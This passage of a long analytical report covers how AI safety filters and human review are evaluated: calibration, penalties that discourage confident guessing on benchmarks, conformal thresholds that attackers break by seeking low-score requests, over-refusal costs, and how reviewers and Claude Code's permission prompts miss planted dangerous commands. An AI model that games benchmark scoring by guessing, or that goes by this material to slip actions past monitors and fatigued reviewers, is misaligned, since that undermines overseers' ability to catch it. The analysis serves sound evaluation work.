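| Mistral-7B | 0.197 | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% |

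Qwen and OLMo have nearly the same ECE, yet Qwen made less than a fifth as many errors as OLMo on the half of items each was most confident about. Mistral has the worst ECE of the four, but its error rate fell by more than half. Choosing a moderator by its ECE would have been a mistake here, though these are small models from an older generation and newer ones may do better. The error rates also count missed harm and false alarms equally, on a test where half the items are harmful, so a buyer would need separate curves for the two errors.

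The source of the confidence score also matters. For every general model, a 1-to-10 confidence rating in the model's output was better calibrated than the probability the model assigned to its verdict. The probability was better at ranking errors, so it would be better for choosing which cases to review.

The wording of ordinary answers is a poor substitute for a confidence score. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge, so a company that escalated only hedged answers would miss most of the errors. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% versus 40%), but hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

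### Why guessing pays

Most language-model tests give a model no reason to abstain. A correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn zero. A model with probability p of being right earns p points on average by answering, so even an unlikely guess has a higher expected score than abstaining.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions, and their guesses on the other 40 would be right a quarter of the time. If only correct answers earn points, the model that answers "I don't know" to those 40 scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 70 but also gives 30 wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such scoring helps explain why models still produce confident falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and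 the tenth gave partial credit.

Their remedy is to deduct k points for a wrong answer. The right value of k depends on how confident a model should be before it answers:

- Answering earns p − (1 − p) × k points on average.
- This beats the zero points for abstaining when p > k/(1 + k).
- To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, set k/(1 + k) = t, which gives k = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper gives 2 points for 75%, apparently by mistake.) With a penalty of 1, the model that guesses falls to 40 points and the one that abstains stays at 60.

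Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the threshold in the instructions. Otherwise, whether a cautious model or a bold one ranks first could depend on an undisclosed penalty. An evaluator could also vary the threshold and check whether the model's behaviour changes appropriately, without asking it for probabilities.

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model's confidence estimates are reasonably accurate. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimated at least a 50% chance of success on each of the 87 conjectures, so a penalty of 1 would have given it no reason to skip any. With 9 right and 78 wrong, it would have scored 9 − 78 = −69, compared with 0 for skipping them all.

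Penalties also suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that a model should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in work such as coding a new feature.

### AA-Omniscience and the hallucination rate

The company's own test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), does penalise wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which models must answer without searching the web. The score is 100 × (correct answers − incorrect answers) ÷ all questions, so k is 1 and a model raises its expected score by answering when it is more than 50% confident. A model that never answered would score zero, which would have put it fourth out of the 36 models tested. As with a filter that refuses everything, a net score alone doesn't show that such a model is useless.

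The test also reports a hallucination rate:

- hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + unanswered)

The denominator leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one. This is very different from the share of its answers that are wrong.

On 24 July 2026, Claude Opus 5 took first place on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines several tests of capability, with a score of 61. According to Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026), its accuracy on AA-Omniscience was 7 points higher than its predecessor Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate was also 14 points higher, at 50%.

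Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that accuracy rose from 53% to 60%. Out of 100 questions, Opus 4.8 would get 53 right and about 17 wrong, while Opus 5 would get 60 right and 20 wrong. If Opus 5 left the other 20 unanswered, its wrong answers would make up half of the questions it didn't get right, but only a quarter of those it answered. With one point subtracted for each wrong answer, as might suit a quiz, the net score would rise from 36 with Opus 4.8 to 40 with Opus 5. With nine points subtracted, for a user such as a pharmacist who wants at least 90% confidence, it would fall from −100 to −120.

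In October 2026 Artificial Analysis released *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't comparable with those from the previous version. A different model led on each measure, with Gemini 4 Carbon having the highest net score (54), Claude Fable 5.1 the highest accuracy (68%) and Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate (4%). The published figures are enough to work out how Carbon and Fable 5.1 got their scores.

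| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59 | 68 |
| Incorrect | 5 | 22 |
| Partially correct or unanswered | 36 | 10 |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gets 9 more questions right than Carbon and 17 more wrong. They would tie with a penalty of about 0.54 for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 35%. On these questions at least, Carbon is the better choice for anyone who wants a model to be more than 35% sure before it answers.

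Fable's result may partly reflect the work of a different model, because the test allowed Fable to fall back on another model. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that 9% of the questions went to Opus 4.8 when the original Fable 5 was tested on the earlier version of the test.

### Scores on unfamiliar inputs

Calibration on one set of inputs often doesn't carry over to another. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to state better-calibrated confidence on mathematics problems. The training also helped on other kinds of questions, but the models' confidence there still differed from their accuracy.

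Filters' confidence scores are also poorly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average expected calibration error (ECE), across seven benchmarks held out from training, of 0.138 for Qwen3Guard 8B, 0.127 for Llama Guard 4 and 0.198 for ShieldGemma 2B. Its own filter did best, at 0.088. Qwen3Guard 8B had the lowest error rates on direct requests in BELLS-O, so a filter can sort requests very well even when its scores are off by an average of 14 percentage points, about 25 times the 0.56% threshold.

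An uncalibrated filter can escalate far more cases than planned. *UniGuard* (2026) set a confidence threshold so that a filter would decide at least 80% of cases itself and escalate the rest. On three unfamiliar benchmarks, the uncalibrated filter decided only 34%, 42% and 41%. A company that had hired enough reviewers for a fifth of its cases would have had about three times that many to review. A filter trained for calibration decided a substantially larger share itself.

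A model added to judge when a filter is wrong can also have poorly calibrated confidence scores. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such models on 13 datasets they hadn't seen in training, and the best combination still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206.

### What conformal risk control guarantees

Conformal risk control is a way to set a threshold without assuming that the scores are calibrated. The developer collects n harmful requests, runs them through the system and chooses the loosest threshold at which no more than m of them would lead to an unsafe release. To keep the unsafe release rate at or below α, m must satisfy:

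- (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

For a limit of 1% and 1,000 harmful requests, m can be at most 9. The proof is short if every harmful request that gets past the filter counts as a release and no scores are tied:

- Put the threshold at the score of the (m + 1)th lowest of the n requests, and release anything below it.
- The next harmful request gets through only if its score is among the m + 1 lowest of all n + 1 requests.
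- If the next request comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank.
- Its chance of getting through is therefore (m + 1) ÷ (n + 1).

The proof depends only on the order of the scores, not their values, so a badly calibrated filter can still meet the limit. Even a filter whose scores are random can meet it, though it would have to refuse about 99% of benign requests as well. The method guarantees nothing about false refusals unless the developer sets a separate limit for them.

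The guarantee is also an average over all the samples the developer might have drawn. If the developer allows 9 releases in 1,000, the true release rate at the chosen threshold would be above 1% for nearly half of all samples and above 1.5% for about 7% of them. The guarantee doesn't apply to each type of request separately either, so requests for help with cyberattacks could get through 5% of the time if other harmful requests rarely did.

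Most importantly, the guarantee no longer holds when the harmful requests change. The proof assumes that the next request is equally likely to have any rank by score, but attackers look for requests with low scores. Suppose a threshold releases 1% of familiar attacks and 90% of a new kind. If the new kind grows to 10% of all attacks, the unsafe release rate rises to 9.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 90%).

That example is realistic. Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary benign prompts and kept it fixed. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%, depending on the detector and the kind of attack. Biswas didn't use conformal thresholds, but one set on the same prompts would have had the same weakness. Developers can recalibrate on recent attacks once they have found and labeled them, but this restores the guarantee only if future attacks resemble the recent ones.

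A change in the base rate alone doesn't break the guarantee, which limits only the share of harmful requests that get through.

### What poor calibration costs each approach

Unreliable confidence scores affect the pricing approach most. It can still be used to compare finished systems, because the comparison uses observed error rates. But deriving a threshold from the prices of the two errors requires treating the score as a probability. If the score is wrong near the threshold, the filter in effect applies a different price ratio from the one the buyer declared. A company could publish a ratio of 178 to 1 in good faith while its filter behaved as if the ratio were 50 to 1. To avoid this, the company could test several thresholds on labelled traffic and pick the one with the lowest total cost, though it would need a sample with enough harmful requests and a good estimate of the base rate.

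Confidence scores do not need to be calibrated to meet a safety floor if the evaluator sets the threshold on labelled examples. If the scores rank requests poorly, however, the filter has to refuse more benign requests to meet the floor. The greater danger is that the system no longer meets the floor once attackers change their methods, while its certificate still lists an unsafe release rate of 1%. A floor should therefore come with a date and a plan for retesting.

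A headline unsafe release rate doesn't depend on calibration as long as the buyer uses the tested threshold on similar requests. But if the buyer changes the threshold, a poorly calibrated score is little help in predicting the new rate. Using expected calibration error (ECE) as the headline measure would be worse, because OLMo would look almost as good as Qwen despite missing six times as much harmful material.

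Publishing the whole set of trade-offs is the most reliable approach, because a table of both error rates at many thresholds is useful even if the scores only rank the items. A buyer can pick a row by its error rates and ignore the score beside it. But buyers whose traffic differs from the test set can't rely on those rates or use the scores to adjust them. An evaluator could help by publishing the score and correct label for every test item, as Hu does. Buyers could then reweight the items to match their own base rate and check the scores near the threshold they plan to use.

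## What human review costs and how well it works

A company can send the cases its filter is unsure about to a human reviewer. In theory, this can reduce both unsafe releases and false refusals. Suppose a filter detects 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, and the model answers everything the filter lets through. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, the filter flags 99 of them, along with 495 of the 9,900 benign ones. If the system refuses every flagged request, its unsafe release rate is 1% and its false refusal rate is 5%. If reviewers who never make mistakes check the flagged requests instead, the false refusal rate falls to zero. The company could then make the filter stricter to reduce unsafe releases as well.

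A system that escalates every request to human reviewers makes no unsafe releases or false refusals itself, but at two minutes per request, reviewing 10,000 requests takes about 333 hours of staff time. A report on a system with reviewers should therefore include how much work they do and how well they do it.

| Figure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Requests sent to a person ÷ all requests |
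| Minutes per case | Staff time from opening a case to recording a decision |
| Share of real problems | Harmful cases ÷ all escalated cases |
| Reviewer error | Harmful cases released ÷ harmful cases reviewed, and benign cases refused ÷ benign cases reviewed |
| Queue delay | Time from escalation to decision, as a median and a high percentile |
| Capacity | Cases the staff can decide in a day at the stated minutes per case |
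| Undecided share | Escalated cases that nobody decides ÷ all escalated cases |

The last figure adapts the "uninvestigated rate" that *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines for security alerts. Some researchers already report burden and errors together. For example, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares ways of controlling AI agents on how many required actions the agents complete, how many unwanted actions users block, how many prompts users get and how much time they spend on them.

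### How many flags are real

The share of flags that are real depends on the base rate π, the detection rate d and the false alarm rate a:

- share of real flags = π × d ÷ (π × d + (1 − π) × a)

The same filter gives very different results at two base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful requests flagged | Benign requests flagged | All flags | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 495 | 594 | 17% |
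| 0.1% | 10 | 499 | 509 | 2% |

When harmful requests become ten times rarer, the reviewers' workload falls by only 14%, because nearly all of it comes from benign requests. Detecting a larger share of the harmful requests hardly helps, since there is at most one more to find. For half of the flagged requests to be harmful, the developer would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% at the higher base rate, and to 0.1% at the lower one.

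*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. Its example is a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

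Axelsson thought that so many false alarms would teach the security officer to ignore all of them, even if there was time to check each one. He had no experiments on security staff and relied on research in places such as power stations and paper mills. But reviewers do have an incentive to ignore flags, because at the 0.1% base rate, a reviewer who released every flagged request without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

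Reviewers' expectations about errors can also change how much they check. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), reviewers checked drafts of which 30% contained an error. When they were told the error rate was 3%, they looked up no facts in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of briefs. When they were told the true rate, they looked up facts in every review, and no wrong figure reached the client. The reviewers were apparently language models, so this is at best suggestive about people.

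### What a fallible reviewer does to the error rates

A reviewer who sees only flagged requests can release some of them but can't stop anything the filter missed. Compared with refusing every flagged request, review therefore reduces false refusals but can't reduce unsafe releases, and it may increase them by an amount that depends on the reviewer.

| What happens to the 594 flags | Unsafe release rate | False refusal rate |
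|---|---|---|
| The system refuses them all | 1% | 5% |
| A perfect reviewer decides | 1% | 0% |
| A reviewer stops 90% of harmful and 5% of benign cases | 11% | 0.25% |
| A reviewer stops 44% of harmful and 10% of benign cases | 56% | 0.5% |

The error rates in the last row come from *EduPanel* (2026), in which experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted and objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Judging harmful requests is a different task, so the row only illustrates how a reviewer with these error rates would affect a good filter.

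A second look by a machine has the same effect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for Claude Code, a coding agent that writes and runs code on a user's computer. A quick first stage blocks 8.5% of benign actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second stage, which reconsiders only what the first stage flagged, cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. The miss rates come from only 52 actions, but both rates were bound to move in these directions because the second stage can only overturn blocks.

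### When flags exceed capacity

Suppose the 594 flags arrive every day and two reviewers each spend six hours a day on them. At two minutes per case, they can decide 360 cases a day, leaving 234 undecided. If the reviewers pick cases at random and make no mistakes, about 39 of the undecided cases are harmful and 195 are benign. The company has three options for the 234 undecided cases.

| Undecided cases | Unsafe release rate | False refusal rate | Delay |
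|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1% | 0% | Backlog grows by 234 cases a day |
| Go through | 40% | 0% | None added |
| Are refused | 1% | 2% | None added |

Under the first policy, the backlog after five days would be more than three days' work, and few people would still want the answer by the time it arrived. A report that gives only the two error rates would leave out this delay and make the policy look perfect. If reviewers instead rushed to finish all 594 cases in the same twelve hours, they would have only 73 seconds for each, and the shortage of time would show up as reviewer error.

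Queues form even when there are enough reviewers on average, because cases arrive in bursts, and users wait much longer when reviewers are busy nearly all the time. In the standard model of a single reviewer with random arrivals and random review times, the average wait is the average review time multiplied by b/(1 − b), where b is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average two minutes, the average wait is 8 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80% of the time, 38 minutes at 95% and more than three hours at 99%.

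If staff can't review everything, they should start with the riskiest cases. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues, 2026) ranks security alerts so that staff can work down the list until they run out of time. The ranking gives more weight to alerts that are rare, irregular or severe, or that cluster on one machine. Across eight datasets, its average AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.72 for ranking by severity alone. If the scores of harmful and benign flags followed bell curves of equal width, reviewing 360 of the 594 flags would leave about 39 harmful cases unreviewed with a random order, 16 with an AUROC of 0.72 and 2 with an AUROC of 0.92. Uetz and colleagues assume that every alert takes the same time to review, so the gain would be smaller where some cases take much longer than others.

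### Alerts in hospitals and security teams

Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after too many warnings. Hospitals have studied it for decades, because their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. A high override rate doesn't prove alert fatigue, because the alerts may be wrong.

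Most of the studies therefore had pharmacists or doctors judge afterwards whether overrides were appropriate. In one study of outpatients, doctors overrode 77% of drug-allergy alerts and 78% of alerts about kidney function. The judges approved of 92% of the allergy overrides but only 12% of the kidney ones. Doctors therefore wrongly dismissed about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, although the override rates were almost identical. Five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides.

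Doctors are right to override some alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* found that only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically relevant, though the researchers had chosen medicines whose alerts doctors often overrode. Doctors seem to pay more attention to alerts that are more selective. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers that appeared only for patients whose genes make them process some of these drugs slowly. Doctors overrode 37% of these warnings overall, but 60% when the patient had taken such drugs before and about 4% otherwise. That difference suggests they were using judgment more than acting out of habit.

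Security teams have more items to review. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts recorded by one American research centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, and 0.01% were connected to a successful attack. If all nine people had spent eight hours a day only reviewing alerts, they would have had 11 seconds for each alert at the lower volume and 2 seconds at the higher. From 2020, the centre automatically blocked some suspicious traffic so that staff didn't have to read every alert.

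This centre isn't typical, partly because researchers worldwide can connect to its network. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) gives about 100 alerts a day for the median organisation and nearly 1,000 for the largest, but also cites reports of well over 10,000. These figures probably differ because organisations define alerts differently as well as receiving different numbers of them.

About half the alerts at the research centre (49%) were "benign triggers", in which the software correctly recognised an event that had a legitimate explanation. Another 27% were attacks that failed. *99% False Positives*, an interview study of 21 security practitioners by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, likewise found that most supposed false alarms were benign triggers. AI filters also produce benign triggers. A filter that flags a security tester's request for attack code has recognised the topic correctly, but a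 reviewer needs to know whether the tester has permission, which the request may not show.

Some of this workload is avoidable. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that detection rules caused significantly more work when they didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones or didn't limit repeated alerts. Rules that looked for very general signs of an attack also caused more work. Engineers write these general rules because they believe they catch more attacks, so any extra detections should be weighed against the extra staff time.

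### Permission prompts in coding agents

Users of coding agents are also reviewers, since many agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of these prompts, and later reported 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

As with hospital alerts, the approval rate can't show whether people are paying attention. If 1 command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.5% and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they read plans more closely. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and most rejected plans are presumably not dangerous.

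A better test of human review is to insert a dangerous command and see which reviewers notice it. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and Anthropic's classifier | 137 |
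| Only the classifier | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. If either could have blocked a command, together they would have caught 89.6%, so the testers added very little here. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, although people who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

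These results call for some caution because Anthropic published them to justify replacing most prompts with its classifier. The testers had none of their own code at risk, and people may be more careful on real projects. The comparison also covers only detection, and a classifier that blocked everything would score 100% on that measure. The 0.4% false alarm rate comes from Anthropic's earlier tests on its own employees' work.

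The pattern was similar in real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. However, users chose their own settings, and people who approve commands by hand may do different work.

Many users avoid permission prompts. In Anthropic's data, 62% have at some point bypassed permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports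 evidently involved both). Because the study only covers reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval goes wrong.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, because they may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A company would make this mistake if it used the 97% approval rate as evidence that users wanted fewer checks.

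### Better evidence helps, at a price

People approve fewer dangerous actions when they can see what they are approving. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about actions proposed by an agent. Half the actions broke a rule the user had set. Some did so only because of an earlier step, for example by sending an approved recipient a file that contained prohibited data. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

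| What the screen showed | Unsafe actions approved | Benign actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact command details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's rules and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals drop sharply from the first screen to the last. The drop from the third to the fourth could be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory.

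Even with the best screen, people approved a quarter of the unsafe actions. The conditions should have helped them, since half the actions were unsafe and each person made only 12 decisions. If the same rates held for 10,000 actions of which 1% were unsafe, replacing the first screen with the last would stop 31 more unsafe actions. It would also block 578 more benign ones, or about 19 for each extra unsafe action stopped, and take roughly 47 more hours.

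A reviewer's confidence is a poor sign that they have checked properly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people use a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a hidden defect and sometimes visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Many checked the code, but with generic tests that couldn't have revealed the problem. A record that someone reviewed an output is therefore weak evidence that the review could have found a defect.

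Reviewers don't always correct the errors they notice. The experts in *EduPanel* gave lower agreement scores to planted errors than to correct ratings, but rarely changed their own ratings afterwards. Evaluations of human review should measure the final decision, because that is what reaches the user.

### The work left to users

False refusals also create work for users, who rephrase, appeal or go elsewhere. Company records can easily misrepresent this burden. Suppose System A's 990 wrongly refused users all rephrase their question, get refused again and succeed on the third attempt. The company would then record 1,980 false refusals among 11,880 benign requests, and the false refusal rate would rise from 10% to 17% even though all 990 users eventually got an answer. If they had given up after the first refusal, the rate would have stayed at 10%. Evaluators should therefore link repeated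 attempts at the same task and report how many users eventually succeed.

The staff who review escalations also review appeals. If a tenth of the 990 users appealed, reviewers would have 99 more cases, or 3.3 hours of work at two minutes each.

Users who leave are the hardest to count, and there is little evidence about them. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safeguards intervened so often. This is one businessman's account, and he gave no numbers. But people with specialised needs have the most reason to leave, and their departure would make the false refusal rate among the remaining users look better.

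Coding agents can take over some of the rephrasing. When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Automatic retries save users work when a false alarm occurs, but false alarms still aren't rare. At a false-block rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 100 benign actions has a 33% chance of at least one false block if the errors are independent.

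### Where people catch what machines miss

The best case for human review is that people sometimes know things the machine doesn't, and only the user knows what they meant by a request. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real dangerous actions, collected partly from sessions in which an employee had refused permission, and the classifier missed about nine. In most of the misses that the company examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

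People can also review cases that automated systems have not flagged. Yang and colleagues found that network alerts could not have revealed 4 of the 11 successful attacks they investigated. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the review of American food-assistance payments. If AI flagged every error of the kinds it can detect, reviewing only the flagged cases would bring 21 jurisdictions to their accuracy target. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases would raise that number to 27. These results depend on assumed error and correction rates, but a company could apply the same idea by having staff read a random sample of the requests its filter passed.

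Several AI reviewers together catch more errors than one, but they can still miss some. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers. The best single AI reviewer caught 71, and all the AI reviewers together caught 93. In each of the seven they missed, Litvak had deleted information from the paper. No people took the same test, so we don't know whether human reviewers would have caught those seven.

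### Learning when to defer

Since reviewers are better at some cases than others, a system should send them the cases where they help most. Researchers call this learning to defer. It extends the earlier rule for escalation, which assumed that reviewers never make mistakes. As before, p is the probability that an output is harmful, and U, F and E are the prices of an unsafe release, a false refusal and a review. Let m be the probability that the reviewer releases a harmful output and r the probability that they refuse a harmless one. The expected costs are:

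- release: p × U
- refuse: (1 − p) × F
- escalate: E + p × m × U + (1 − p) × r × F

The system picks the cheapest option. At the earlier prices of $1,000 per unsafe release, $5 per false refusal and $1 per review, reviewer error makes a large difference.

| Reviewer | Escalate when p is between |
|---|---|
| Never wrong | 0.1% and 80% |
| Misses 10% of harmful outputs, refuses 5% of harmless ones | 0.14% and 3.6% |
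| Misses 86% of harmful outputs, refuses 5% of harmless ones | Never |

With the second reviewer, the system should refuse anything with more than a 3.6% chance of harm, because a one-in-ten chance of missing a $1,000 harm costs more than the refusals that review would avoid. The third reviewer misses about as much as Anthropic's testers did, and at these prices no case is worth sending to that reviewer.

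A system that learns to defer estimates p, m and r for each kind of case from past decisions. If it finds that reviewers judge medical questions well but obscure code badly, for example, it might escalate only the medical questions. When reviewers are scarce, it can start with the cases where escalation saves the most.

*CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a similar system for security teams that imitates analysts' past actions to close benign alerts and escalate critical ones. Such systems reportedly reduce workload and miss few real problems, but they can fail on unfamiliar patterns and need a large, well-maintained history of decisions.

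That history has to show whether the reviewers were right, because a system trained to copy people who approve nearly everything would learn to do the same. Companies can measure m by planting harmful cases among the real ones, as Anthropic's vendor did. Adding 40 planted cases to the 509 daily flags at the 0.1% base rate would take 80 minutes of staff time. It would also raise the proportion of reviewed cases that are harmful from 2% to 9%, which might give reviewers more reason to keep reading.

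## How money, delay and counting rules change the ranking

Human review reduces errors but takes staff time and adds delay. Developers can make a similar trade by letting the model reason for longer or by using a larger one, so a ranking by score alone partly reflects who spent the most. It also reflects how the evaluator counted refusals, cheating and timeouts. On one science test in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 ranked either second or 94th, depending on how the evaluator counted the questions the model declined.

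### Accuracy and running time

The research institute Epoch AI used its own test runs from 2025 to estimate how much longer the more accurate models take. The runs covered three sets of questions: GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science, and two sets of competition mathematics, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME. For each set, Epoch kept only the models on the frontier of accuracy and speed. It then fitted this relationship:

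- error rate = a × (seconds per question)^−b

Here a sets the overall level and b measures how quickly errors fall as running time rises. Halving the error rate requires multiplying the running time by 2^(1/b). The last column of the table follows from Epoch's multiples.

| Questions | Models on the frontier | Increase in time that halves errors (90% interval) | Fall in errors when time doubles |
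|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6.0 times (5.3–11.3) | 24% |
| MATH Level 5 | 8 | 1.7 times (1.5–2.4) | 60% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 11 | 2.8 times (2.4–3.3) | 37% |

On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI's o3-mini at medium effort answered 74% of questions correctly and took 19 seconds per question. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 84% correctly and took 61 seconds. Gemini's error rate was about two-fifths lower, but it took more than three times as long.

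These multiples compare the best models at each speed, so they don't predict what happens when somebody gives one model more time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 66% to 77% on GPQA Diamond when Epoch allowed it 16,000 tokens of reasoning, and its time per question rose from 13 seconds to 113. With 64,000 tokens it took 164 seconds and still got 77%. A slow model isn't necessarily accurate, either. DeepSeek-R1 took 279 seconds per question and did slightly worse than o3-mini, which took 19 seconds.

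The timings are also rough because Epoch ran the models on different dates and providers change how fast they serve a model. Most of the frontier models came from OpenAI and Google, and without those two companies the multiples rise to 8.9, 2.5 and 3.0. The general pattern still holds, but the exact figures are too uncertain for a buyer to rely on, especially for newer models.

### When extra spending buys nothing

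Epoch's tests call a model once per question. Agents make many calls, so their costs vary far more. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) tested 9 models on 9 agent benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000.

In 21 of 36 comparisons, a higher reasoning setting gave equal or lower accuracy. The paper's abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties, and a split of 21 to 15 could easily arise by chance if effort made no difference. The result is better evidence that extra reasoning had no reliable benefit than that it reduced accuracy. For Anthropic's models, the "high" setting also allowed only 4,096 tokens of reasoning, a quarter of the smallest allowance in Epoch's tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

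The most expensive run was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of the nine benchmarks. Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose tokens cost less than a hundredth as much as those of Claude Opus 4.1, was on it in seven. This is partly because the cheapest system is always on the frontier, however badly it does.

Kapoor and colleagues use a stricter test than dominance. They keep an agent on the frontier only if no mixture of other agents beats it, because a buyer can split tasks between agents. Suppose agent A costs $1 per task and solves 40% of tasks, agent B costs $5 and solves 60%, and agent C costs $3 and solves 48%. Neither A nor B dominates C, but splitting the tasks evenly between A and B would also cost $3 per task and solve 50%. Under this rule, fewer than a third of the models were on the frontier of a typical benchmark. However, splitting tasks only makes sense if the buyer cares about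 average results, and a hospital may not want to give half its patients a worse system.

The software that connects a model to its tools can matter as much as the model. On a web-browsing benchmark, GPT-5 with one such program cost $171 to test and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, but their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model by 80% after its release, which could move the model onto a frontier without any change in its abilities. Kapoor and colleagues therefore report tokens as well as dollars. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier in three of eight benchmarks but on the dollar frontier in only one.

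### What an index point costs

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index shows that list price is a poor guide to the final bill. On 1 September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) published these results for Claude Fable 5.1 and two earlier models, all on the same version of the index.

| Model and effort setting | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, max | 66 | $3.76 |
| Fable 5.1, xhigh (one step lower) | 65 | $2.72 |
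| Opus 5, max | 63 | $2.34 |
| Fable 5, max | 62 | $3.14 |

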